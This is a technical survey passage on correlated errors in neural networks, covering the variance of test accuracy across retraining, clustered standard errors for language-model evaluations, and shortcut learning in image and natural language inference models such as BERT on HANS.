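# Correlated errors in neural networks and their hidden common causes

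## What it means for errors to be correlated or to share a cause

A neural network's errors are correlated when it gets certain inputs wrong together more often than its error rate on each of them would imply. Errors share a cause when a single change to the training data, the network or the inputs would correct a whole group of them. The two properties are related, but neither guarantees the other. If a hundred errors share a cause, one repair may fix them all, whereas unrelated errors may each need their own. When errors are correlated, a test score is less precise than the number of test questions suggests.

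A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance an X-ray to "fracture" or "no fracture". When the classifier is a neural network, its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which are the same for every input. The network processes an input in stages. Each stage multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and, after a simple further step, passes the results on. These intermediate results, called activations, differ from one input to the next.

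A training run starts with a network's weights set at random and gradually adjusts them until the outputs mostly match the correct labels in a large collection of examples, the training set. Researchers then count the network's mistakes on a test set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. Language models are neural networks that predict the next word of a text. On a multiple-choice exam, they act as classifiers that choose among the options.

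### The error indicator

The error indicator for a test example is 1 if the network gets the example wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The error rate on a test set is the average of the indicators, and accuracy is 1 minus the error rate. If an indicator equals 1 with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the network gets the example wrong half the time, and is zero when the network always or never gets it wrong.

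The covariance of two error indicators is the probability that both examples fail minus the product of their separate failure probabilities. Suppose two images each fail 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, both images fail together 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they instead fail together 15% of the time, the covariance is 0.11, and dividing by each indicator's variance of 0.16 gives a correlation of about 0.69. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) defines a training procedure as making independent errors on a test set if the covariance is zero for every pair of examples. Because each indicator has only two possible values, zero covariance means the pair is independent.

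### What the randomness is over

A claim that a network fails 20% of the time has to specify 20% of what. A network with fixed weights and no random step in its output always gives the same output for the same image, so its failure probability can be strictly between 0 and 1 only if something varies. Studies differ in what varies, and the same network's errors can be correlated over one source of randomness and independent over another.

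Jordan uses retraining as the source of randomness. Two training runs with the same settings differ only in their random seed, a number that determines the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and any random cropping or flipping of images. An image's failure probability is the share of the resulting networks that misclassify it. Jordan retrained one image classifier tens of thousands of times and found that its errors were close to independent once training ran long enough. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in benchmark scores, treats retraining with new seeds as too expensive for large language models.

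A language model usually draws each word at random from a set of probabilities, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, with no change to its weights. Its failure probability on that question is the share of wrong answers it gives when asked repeatedly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise, and notes that it is of little interest for ordinary classifiers because they can output their best guess directly.

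Researchers can also give the same questions to many models and make two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The first is whether two models fail on the same question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for over 350 models. On one leaderboard, they found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice among three wrong options. The second comparison is whether the same models tend to get two different questions wrong. Only this one concerns correlation between errors on different inputs.

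Differences in overall skill complicate the second comparison. Suppose half the models are weak and fail any given question with probability 0.5, while the other half are strong and fail it with probability 0.1. On average, 30% of the models fail each question. If failures on two questions were independent, 9% of the models would fail both, but 13% do, even though nothing specific links the two questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, therefore compares the results of a group of models with what a single scale of skill would produce, rather than with independence. Such data almost always depart from independence. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates how many independent dimensions the pass/fail results on each of 22 benchmarks contain, relative to a table of independent entries of the same size. The median ratio is 0.21 and the highest is 0.81, where 1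 would mean no structure, but differences in skill alone could produce a low ratio.

Finally, suppose the network's weights are fixed and its output involves no randomness. Whether it errs on a given input is then fixed too, and only the choice of test inputs is random. If the tester draws those inputs independently, the errors are independent, whatever the network has learned. Wang gives the example of a model that always gives the same answer to the same question and is right on half of all possible true-or-false questions. On 100 questions drawn at random, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5, the same as if it had tossed a coin for each answer.

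The useful question about such a network is whether some property of the input predicts error. If the network misclassifies 10% of all X-rays but 80% of those from one scanner, the scanner predicts error very well. The network's errors on two independently drawn X-rays are still uncorrelated. The pattern appears only when someone sorts the images by scanner or by something associated with it.

### From covariances to the spread of scores

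Correlation between errors affects how much the accuracy on a whole test set varies. Write Eᵢ for the error indicator of example i, on a test set of n examples. Then

Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) × [ Σ Var(Eᵢ) + Σ Cov(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) ]

where the first sum runs over the n single examples and the second over all ordered pairs of different examples. The identity is the ordinary rule for the variance of a sum, divided by n² because accuracy is an average. It holds exactly, for any source of randomness. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, apply it to retraining and recommend that researchers report the two sums separately, since the first measures how unsteady the network is on single examples and the second how far the examples move together.

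The variance of the number of errors on n examples is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so on a large test set very small correlations add up. If 10,000 examples each fail in 10% of runs and their errors are independent, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across runs. If every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3 points. That correlation accounts for nearly all of the variance in accuracy, though it would be hard to notice in any one pair of examples.

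Such covariances can arise when a network learns a shortcut, which is a rule that works on the training data but is not the intended one. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays from one hospital and is then used at another. The first hospital's scanner leaves a faint signature in the images, and the network may rely on that signature instead of the bone.

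For example, suppose a test set has 100 X-rays. In ten of them, the signature misleads any network that has learned the shortcut, and every network gets the other 90 right. If half of all training runs learn the shortcut, accuracy is 90% in half of the runs and 100% in the other half, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 5 points. In the identity, the errors on the ten images each have a variance of 0.25, which adds up to 2.5, and the 90 ordered pairs among them each have a covariance of 0.25, which adds up to 22.5. Dividing the total of 25 by 100² gives a variance in accuracy of 0.0025, and so a standard deviation of 0.05. If each of the ten images instead failed in half of the runs independently of the others, the covariances would be zero and the standard deviation would be 1.58 points. The two cases have the same mean accuracy and the same error rate on each image, and differ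 only in how the errors occur together.

The size of the effect depends on how often training produces the shortcut:

| Share of runs that learn the shortcut | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation if the ten fail together | Standard deviation if the ten fail independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 3.00 points | 0.95 points |
| 50% | 95% | 5.00 points | 1.58 points |
| 90% | 91% | 3.00 points | 0.95 points |
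| 99% | 90.1% | 0.99 points | 0.31 points |
| 100% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

When every run learns the shortcut, the ten images fail every time. Their error indicators are then constant, so their covariance is zero and their correlation coefficient is undefined, because it divides zero by zero. Yet the errors still have the same cause, which now lowers the accuracy of every network rather than only some. Zero covariance over retraining therefore rules out only a shared cause that some runs have and others lack. This matters in practice because we would expect nearly every run to learn a shortcut that is easy to learn and works well on the training data.

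Asking one model again has the same limit. As Ali points out, a model's knowledge does not change between passes over the exam, so each question has the same chance of a correct answer on every pass. A missing piece of knowledge may lower that chance on twenty questions at once, but it cannot make their results vary together from pass to pass. If they do vary together, something in the procedure must have changed between passes, such as a random seed shared by all the questions in a pass. A positive correlation here would therefore point to the testing software rather than the model's knowledge.

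Zhou and colleagues interpret high covariance across retraining runs as a sign that the network treats many examples as similar and may be exploiting an artifact they share. That is a reasonable first guess, but the covariance alone shows only that something differs between runs and affects many examples. The difference could simply be that some runs produce better networks overall than others.

### Grouped test questions

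A fixed network's errors are independent if the test inputs are drawn independently, but people often don't build tests that way. A reading exam may ask ten questions about each passage. If a passage is hard for the model, the model is likely to get several of the questions about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage give less information about the model's ability than ten questions on ten passages.

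The variance identity gives the size of the loss. Suppose the questions come in groups of m, that any two error indicators in the same group have correlation ρ, and that different groups are independent. The variance of the average is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent questions, so n questions carry the information of only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size, and survey statisticians have used the correction for decades. With 1,000 questions in groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Each group of ten counts as 2.7 questions, and the whole test as about 270. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error (the standard deviation of the score over repeated draws of the test) rises from 1.3 points to 2.4. A difference of 4 points from a known reference score would look convincing by the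 first figure and unremarkable by the second.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the clustered standard error, the standard remedy in the social sciences, to language models. The calculation does not require a single value of ρ. For every pair of questions in the same group, it multiplies their deviations from the average score and adds the products to the ordinary variance. If scores within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation; if they are uncorrelated, the result equals the ordinary standard error. Miller computed both versions for Anthropic's models on three public tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions carried roughly a ninth of the information that the same number of independent questions would. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM,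 which translates each mathematics problem into many languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the paper, warns that analysts who ignore the grouping may report a difference between two models where none exists.

The same formula applies to repeated answers from one model, but the correlation depends heavily on whether the question is held fixed or varies. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models 529 order-of-magnitude estimation questions and collected about 350 answers from each model to each question. With the question held fixed, and after allowing for differences between batches of answers, the errors of two answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032 depending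 on the model. Across questions, the correlation was 0.906, because a model that overestimates a quantity once tends to overestimate it every time. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent answers, and averaging them reduced the typical error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been scattered around the true value, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

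Errors also correlated between different models, but Fortuna and Bertalanič decline to infer a cause from that. Similar training text, some property of the questions, or mistakes in the answer key would each produce the correlation. In their audit, removing the suspect questions changed little, so the answer key is unlikely to be the main source. Distinguishing between the other two explanations would require changing the training text or the questions and seeing which errors disappear.

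### Shared causes, and the objection that everything has one

A shared cause is something in the training data, the weights or the input whose removal corrects a group of errors and leaves most other errors unchanged. This definition, which is based on intervention, applies whether or not the cause varies across runs. The scanner signature is therefore a shared cause of the ten misclassified X-rays whether half of the runs learned the shortcut or all of them did, because removing it corrects all ten in either case.

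Wang, Adebayo and colleagues use a similar definition to sort a network's errors into groups that are "wrong for the same reason". They define the reason for a prediction as the effect that removing each training example would have on it, which they estimate with influence functions instead of retraining. Two errors belong together if the same training examples push them in the same direction. The definition here is broader because it also includes causes that someone removes from the weights or the input.

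Saying that a network's errors share a cause is empty if the training set and the weights count as shared causes, because then all of its errors always share one. Every error depends on the training set, since there would be no trained network without it. Every error also depends on the weights, since setting them all to zero would change every prediction.

By the second half of the definition, a useful cause has to be specific, so that an intervention on it corrects a group of errors and leaves the others alone. Deleting the whole training set fails this test because it replaces one set of errors with another, larger one. Suppose the X-ray network makes five further mistakes that have nothing to do with the scanner. An intervention that corrects nine of the ten scanner errors and none of the other five acts on something particular to the ten. Doubling the amount of training data might correct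 eight of the ten and four of the five. That would be better for the hospital, but it would not show that the ten errors share a specific cause, because it corrects the same proportion of errors outside the group as inside it. Specificity is a matter of degree, so researchers have to report how many errors an intervention corrects inside and outside the group, along with any previously correct answers it spoils.

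The claim that a group of errors shares a cause can also be trivial, because almost any change to a network corrects some errors, and one could always call those errors the group. The claim has content only if the group is fixed before the intervention, or if the same intervention also corrects new errors that fit the same description. Interventions that involve retraining need a further check, since a new seed alone changes some errors. If the intervention removes training data, the fair comparison is with a network retrained after removing the same amount of randomly chosen data.

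Even a careful removal can fail to reveal a real cause. If the X-rays from that scanner also have an unusual border, a network trained on images without the signature may rely on the border and fail on the same ten pictures. In that case, either feature is enough to produce the errors, so removing only one does not correct them.

The data, the weights and the input are often three points along the same causal path. The scanner signature appears in the training images, training adjusts some of the weights to respond to it, and a test image that contains it triggers the response. One could intervene at any of these points by deleting or relabeling the training images and retraining, switching off the part of the network that responds, or erasing the signature from the test image. Editing the input is usually the easiest and needs no access to the network, but it requires a guess about what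 to edit. Changing the data also requires a guess, as well as a new training run. Working on the weights could in principle avoid the guess, because whatever the network relies on must have left some trace there. But the response to the signature may be spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, partly because networks can store more features than they have dimensions. Switching those weights off would then disturb correct answers along with the ten wrong ones.

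## Sixty thousand trainings of one image classifier

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier's errors occur together is to train it many times and count how often they do. Jordan did this in a study published in 2023 and revised in 2024. He used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 10,000 set aside for testing. He trained a small nine-layer ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, for 4, 16 and 64 epochs, or passes through the training images. He ran each version 60,000 times with different random seeds. He also included 60,000 untrained networks with random weights.

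After 64 epochs, the networks classified 94.42% of the test images correctly on average. The standard deviation across runs was 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. That gap is large for this test, where the top two methods have differed by less than a point for most of its history. Researchers who run each method only once could mistake a lucky random seed for a better method.

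### Pairs of images

If errors are independent, as defined earlier, the error indicators of every two test images have zero covariance over retraining. Jordan illustrates this with test images 776 and 796. Of the 60,000 networks trained for 64 epochs, 36.2% got image 776 right and 60.7% got image 796 right. If the errors are independent, 21.97% should get both right, and 21.83% did. The shortfall is about 80 networks, and chance alone would typically produce a deviation of nearly 60.

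If all pairs behave like this one, the covariances in the variance identity are zero, and the spread of accuracy depends only on the 10,000 separate error rates. Those rates predict a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points after 64 epochs, close to the observed 0.149. After only 4 epochs, the prediction is 0.22 points, far below the observed 0.56. Covariances account for about 85% of the variance in these 4-epoch runs, although the average correlation needed to produce them is below 0.001. This is probably because some of these short runs had made more progress than others, which would change their results on many images at once.

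Positive and negative covariances cancel, so the total could match closely even if some pairs were correlated. Jordan also checked each pair. Among nearly 50 million pairs, he found only five in which the share of networks that got both images right differed by more than 2 percentage points from the share expected if errors were independent. The conference version of the paper describes the images in these pairs as "visually similar".

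This check is good at detecting groups of images that fail together. Suppose some runs learn a shortcut that makes them fail on four particular test images, and the other runs get all four right. Four images form six pairs, and each pair would exceed the 2-point threshold if between 3% and 97% of runs learned the shortcut. Since only five pairs exceeded it, no such group of four exists. The check is much weaker for easy images. If an image fails in fewer than 2% of runs, its covariance with any other image is below 2 points, however closely the two are linked.

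### Why lucky seeds do not stay lucky

Jordan next asked whether networks with higher test scores would also do better on new images. He split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and compared each network's scores on them. After short training, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, but after 64 epochs this relationship had almost vanished. The quarter of networks that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the single best network did not beat it at all. Someone who trained many networks and kept the one with the highest test score would gain almost nothing on new images.

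The reason is that a run's errors on different images are independent. Each run gets some of the doubtful images right by chance, and a lucky run gets more of them right than most. That luck does not carry over to a fresh set of images, where the run can be expected to do only as well as the average run.

Jordan makes this precise with the error rate on the whole population of images from which the test set came. Nobody can measure that rate exactly, but he proves that its variance across runs equals the average covariance between the errors on two randomly drawn images. An unbiased estimate is

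n / (n − 1) × [ Var(accuracy) − (1/n²) Σ Var(Eᵢ) ]

where accuracy and the error indicators Eᵢ refer to a test set of n images. The formula subtracts the variance that independent errors would produce and rescales what remains. It gives a standard deviation in underlying accuracy of 0.52 points after 4 epochs and 0.033 points after 64.

The second figure limits how much any hidden difference between runs can matter. If half of the fully trained networks had a defect that the other half lacked, and the defect only added errors, it could add no more than about seven per 10,000 images, because a larger number would produce more spread than Jordan measured. A defect that corrected as many errors as it caused could be larger without adding to the spread, though the check on pairs would reveal it if it strongly affected individual images.

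The differences between runs do not depend on any one source of randomness. Jordan fixed the order of the training images and their random alterations, varied only the initial weights, and still found almost the full spread after 64 epochs (0.158 points against 0.160). He also trained networks from the same seed but multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds.

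### Calibration and the size of the spread

Test scores vary even among trained networks that are almost equally good. Jordan traces this variation to class-wise calibration, a property of repeated training that Jiang and colleagues discovered in 2021. If training is calibrated in this sense, then of all the images that 30% to 40% of runs label "cat", 30% to 40% really are cats. The same must hold for every class and every percentage.

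With two classes, the size of the spread follows in a few steps. Consider the images that a share q of runs label positive. By calibration, a share q of these images are positive, and the runs get them wrong with probability 1 − q. The remaining images are negative, and the runs get them wrong with probability q. The error rate on the whole group is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q). Each image's error indicator has variance q(1 − q), whichever class the image belongs to, so the variance is half the error rate. This holds for every q. For independent errors on a test set of n images, it gives

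Var(accuracy) ≈ err / 2n

where err is the average error rate. The exact theorem adds a term for the variance in underlying accuracy, which is small for fully trained networks. A two-class network with 5% errors on 10,000 images should have a standard deviation of 0.16 points across runs, and a researcher can work this out after training it once. The usual binomial formula gives 0.22 points, because it treats every image as equally likely to fail.

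Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, one for each way of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The predicted spreads matched the measured ones with an R² of 0.996. For k classes, where k is more than two, he proved only a lower bound on the variance, err/(nk). On the ordinary ten-class task, this bound corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075 percentage points, about half of what he observed.

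A later paper by the same researcher, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), tests the link between calibration and variance by reducing the variance. If calibration implies a certain amount of variance, this reduction should make calibration worse. The paper averages a network's predictions over slightly altered copies of each test image. Over 10,000 runs, this lowered the standard deviation of test accuracy from 0.157 to 0.128 percentage points and raised the calibration error from 0.031 to 0.053. The theorems do not explain why training produces calibrated networks, which Jordan calls "largely a mystery".

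### When the errors are not independent

Independence depends on how well the training has converged, which the number of epochs indicates only roughly. The faster training method in the 2024 paper runs for at most 20 epochs, yet the standard deviation in underlying accuracy was only 0.018 to 0.037 points. The original method had about five times as much variance with a similar number of epochs. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and setting it too high increases the variance. When Jordan doubled it from its best value, the estimated variance in underlying accuracy grew fivefold, although the spread of test scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

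Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed a public collection of 1,000 small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The networks averaged only 48.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.36 points. If their errors had been independent, the standard deviation would have been about 0.33 points, based on how often the networks failed on the same images. Most of the variance therefore came from errors that occurred together. The worst tenth of runs scored at least 2 points below the median, and the worst run scored 8 points below it, so a large part of the correlation may come from runs that trained poorly.

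Some larger networks are unstable too. BERT is a language model that researchers adapt to particular tasks through further training, called fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The standard deviation in underlying accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model, BERT-base, and 2.08 points for BERT-large. Choosing the best of several runs is therefore useful for BERT-large, but for BERT-base it mostly selects for luck. Jordan does not speculate about why the larger model is unstable.

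The exception that matters more for finding shared causes is distribution shift, a difference between the data used for training and for testing. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNets with 18 layers on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested all of them on five sets of images:

| Test set | Contents | Standard deviation in underlying accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | photographs from the same source as the training set | 0.034 points |
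| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs chosen to resemble ImageNet | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 0.257 points |

The variance on sketches is 58 times that on the ordinary validation set, so networks that are almost equally good at photographs differ noticeably at sketches. In a typical batch of 50 runs, two will differ by more than a point on sketches.

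The variance could come from a group of about one sketch in 200 that failed together in half of the runs, or from a much weaker link between a larger number of sketches. Networks that did better on ImageNet-Sketch also tended to do better on ImageNet-R (R² = 0.14), which contains many sketch-like images, but they did no better on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001). If some runs had produced networks that classified unfamiliar images better in general, those networks should have done better on ObjectNet too. The differences between runs therefore seem to be specific to sketch-like images.

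### A possible explanation for the shifted test sets

Jordan says in the main text that the reason for the extra variance under distribution shift is unknown. But in an appendix to the revised version, he presents his results as confirming a theory by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They analyse logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results.

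If one of the input numbers is zero in every training example, the weight on that number keeps its random starting value, because training adjusts the weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. This weight has no effect on ordinary test inputs, where the number is also zero, but it adds a random amount to the total when the number is not zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the training data determine the classifier's behaviour on inputs that vary only in ways seen in training, and that the initial weights determine the rest.

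This would also explain why the errors are correlated. Within one run, the same leftover weight multiplies every input with the same unfamiliar property and pushes them all in the same direction. The next run starts from a different value and may push them the other way. If something similar happens in a ResNet trained on photographs, it should classify sketches correctly or incorrectly together, and the effect should carry over to ImageNet-R but not to ObjectNet, as it did.

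The evidence is still indirect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied when pre-training, which replaces random initial weights with weights learned from other data, makes a network more robust. Some of the 55 pre-trained models they tested did substantially better on ImageNet-Sketch than their ordinary accuracy would predict, but on ImageNet-V2 the largest such gain was 1.8 points. That supports the idea that the starting point matters mainly for unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show that differences in random starting weights cause the spread Jordan measured. In logistic regression, runs with the same initial weights would produce the same classifier, whereas Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks varied just as much when only the order of the training images changed. Repeating the ImageNet-Sketch experiment with fixed initial weights would show whether the theory carries over directly.

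### Errors that every run makes

The theory also implies that when every run learns the same shortcut, the resulting errors have a covariance close to zero over retraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a training set in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. A network trained on it would probably rely partly on the background and so misclassify many outdoor cats. Since the training set contains some outdoor cats, such images are not new to the network, and changing the initial weights should not help. Every run would then make much the same mistakes, so the errors would vary little from run to run.

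Errors can have zero covariance across training runs and still share a cause. When Jordan repeatedly trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points, because such training always approaches the same solution. The classifier makes almost the same errors every time, so their covariance is close to zero and they meet the definition of independent errors nearly perfectly.

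Many of the ResNet's errors also recur from run to run. Jordan's figures imply that if one fully trained network gets an image wrong, a second has about a 62% chance of getting it wrong too, compared with 5.6% for an image chosen at random. This is compatible with independence, which is about errors on different images.

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found the same consistency in 27 networks trained on ImageNet. For most images, either nearly all the networks were right or nearly all were wrong, and they usually agreed on the wrong label too. They agreed less on images that looked less like the training set, which fits the larger spread on shifted test sets. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a fine-tuned model entered in a competition, also reports persistent errors across twelve training runs scored on 1,000 test items. All twelve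 runs failed on the same 18 items, which made up just over half of the 35 errors in one of the submitted versions.

If class-wise calibration were exact, every image that all runs label "cat" would be a cat, so no error would appear in every run. Each error that all runs share is therefore a failure of calibration. Its cause may be a wrong label in the test set, an ambiguous picture, or a bias in the training data that affects many images at once. Retraining with new seeds cannot distinguish between these causes.

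In another experiment, Jordan trained networks either on only 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images or without the random alterations normally applied to the images. Each change lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%. Combining the predictions of many networks, which removes errors that only a minority of runs make, raised accuracy to 91.2% for the networks trained without alterations but only to 89.8% for those trained on fewer images. The networks trained on fewer images therefore had more errors that were common to most runs.

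## Language inference models that fail hundreds of sentences together

Jordan's image classifiers made nearly independent errors on ordinary photographs, but differed more from run to run on images unlike the training set. Between 2019 and 2022, language researchers had already found a stronger form of this contrast in networks that scored almost the same on a standard test but differed by dozens of percentage points on some sets of simple sentences. Those networks are now long out of date, but the experiments show directly how a shortcut that only some runs learn can make hundreds of errors occur together.

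### HANS and its three shortcuts

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI, a widely used training set for this task, contains 392,702 sentence pairs. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the right answer is usually "entailment", so a model can do well on such pairs just by checking for shared words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced a test set called HANS, which targets three versions of this shortcut:

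| Shortcut | The premise entails... | A pair the shortcut gets wrong | MNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

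Each row is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. The 261 exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut may do little to stop a model from learning it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could get those right by learning another shortcut about negation.

HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. The models got nearly all of the pairs in the first half right, but in most cases less than 10% of those in the second. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their accuracy was about the same on both halves (75% and 77%), so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain the pattern.

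The researchers then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training set and retrained the models. Most of the errors on HANS disappeared, while BERT's accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test barely changed (84.4%, up from 84.1%). The scarcity of counterexamples in MNLI therefore fits the earlier definition of a shared cause, because changing it corrects a group of errors chosen in advance and leaves accuracy elsewhere almost unchanged.

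The repair could also introduce new errors. In one version, the researchers left out passive sentences that entail their hypotheses but kept those that do not. BERT then got every sentence of the omitted kind wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

### Ten seeds per model

Zhou and colleagues trained eight language inference models ten times each, changing only the random seed. Scores were stable on three standard test sets, but the best and worst runs differed by 10 points on the numerical part of a collection called the Stress Test and by 4 points on HANS.

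If errors are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so standard deviations from test sets of different sizes can't be compared directly. Zhou and colleagues therefore multiplied each standard deviation by the square root of the test set's size, then divided the result by the same quantity for MNLI. Independent errors would typically give a ratio near 1. The highest ratio was 27, for RoBERTa-large on the numerical test. On HANS, the highest was 18, for BERT-large.

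One older network, ESIM, had a ratio of only 0.82 on HANS, probably because every run learned the same shortcut, as in the X-ray example. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had found that ESIM got almost none of the sentences right when the shortcuts failed.

Zhou and colleagues used the variance identity to separate the variation on single examples from the covariance between examples. For BERT, they obtained these standard deviations, in percentage points:

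| Test set | Accuracy | Single examples alone | Covariance alone | Share of variance from covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 44% |
| SNLI-hard (difficult pairs from a standard set) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 46% |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | over 99% |
| Numerical stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 | 99% |

Ten runs give only rough estimates, but the contrast is far too large to be sampling error. The correlation that produces this spread still averages below 0.01 over all pairs of HANS sentences, so it is probably concentrated in parts of the test.

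Heatmaps in the same paper show which examples have correlated predictions. Each point gives the correlation between a network's predictions on two examples, measured over successive moments in training rather than over seeds. The correlations are uniformly low for MNLI, but the HANS heatmap has distinct bright blocks of higher correlation. HANS lists its sentences template by template, so each block corresponds to one template, whose sentences tend to switch between answers at the same points in training.

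A sentence pair that Zhou and colleagues single out is weaker evidence. The two examples have the largest covariance in HANS, 0.278, the highest value that ten runs can produce, because five runs got both right and five got both wrong. But if two unrelated examples each fail in half of all runs, their results will match in all ten runs about once in a thousand times, and HANS contains about 450 million pairs. The two examples also have opposite labels, so a model that always answered "entailment" would get one right and the other wrong.

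### One hundred runs of BERT

A larger experiment shows which errors vary together. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classification layer. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's validation set.

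The networks were also fairly consistent on five of the six parts of HANS. The exception was the 5,000 sentence pairs on which word overlap gives the wrong answer. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%, so the best run got about 2,500 more pairs right than the worst. The range was wider still on individual templates. On one that swaps subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", some runs got no pairs right and one got 66%.

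A run that relies entirely on word overlap answers "entailment" to all 5,000 pairs and gets every one wrong. A run that relies more on word order can get many of them right, so one difference in what two runs have learned affects thousands of answers. A general reluctance to answer "entailment" would also raise accuracy on these pairs, but it would lower accuracy on pairs where "entailment" is correct, and every run scored at least 93% on the word-overlap pairs of that kind.

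Mean accuracy on the subject-object swaps was 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. If errors on the 1,000 pairs were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 1.2 points. The measured spread implies an average correlation between errors of at least 0.19, and is about what five independent sentence pairs would produce.

Most runs seem to rely on word overlap to some extent, so they don't divide neatly into runs that use this shortcut and runs that don't. Mean accuracy on the 5,000 pairs was 28%, and even the best run scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

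McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training could settle on many different solutions that fit MNLI about equally well, so small random differences decide which one a run reaches. This is plausible because only a few hundred of the nearly 400,000 training pairs contradict the shortcuts, and so few pairs have little influence on the overall fit.

All 100 BERT runs failed on the same 526 of the 9,815 MNLI validation examples, about a third of a typical run's errors. Some of these examples arguably have wrong labels. In others, the two sentences share many words but the right answer is not "entailment", which McCoy, Min and Linzen take as further evidence of the word-overlap shortcut. The shortcut may therefore cause some of the errors that every run makes on MNLI, as well as errors that vary together on HANS.

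### A trace in the weights

If runs rely on different shortcuts, the difference must be somewhere in their weights. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for it in the same 100 networks. They took two networks, A and B, and constructed intermediate networks by mixing their weights in varying proportions. They then measured the loss of each mixture (a numerical penalty for wrong or uncertain answers) on ordinary MNLI validation examples. If θ stands for all the weights of a network and L for its loss, the barrier between A and B is

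max over α of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ]

where α runs from 0 to 1. The barrier measures how far the loss rises above a straight line between its values for A and B. A high barrier means that the two networks work well separately but that some mixture of them does not.

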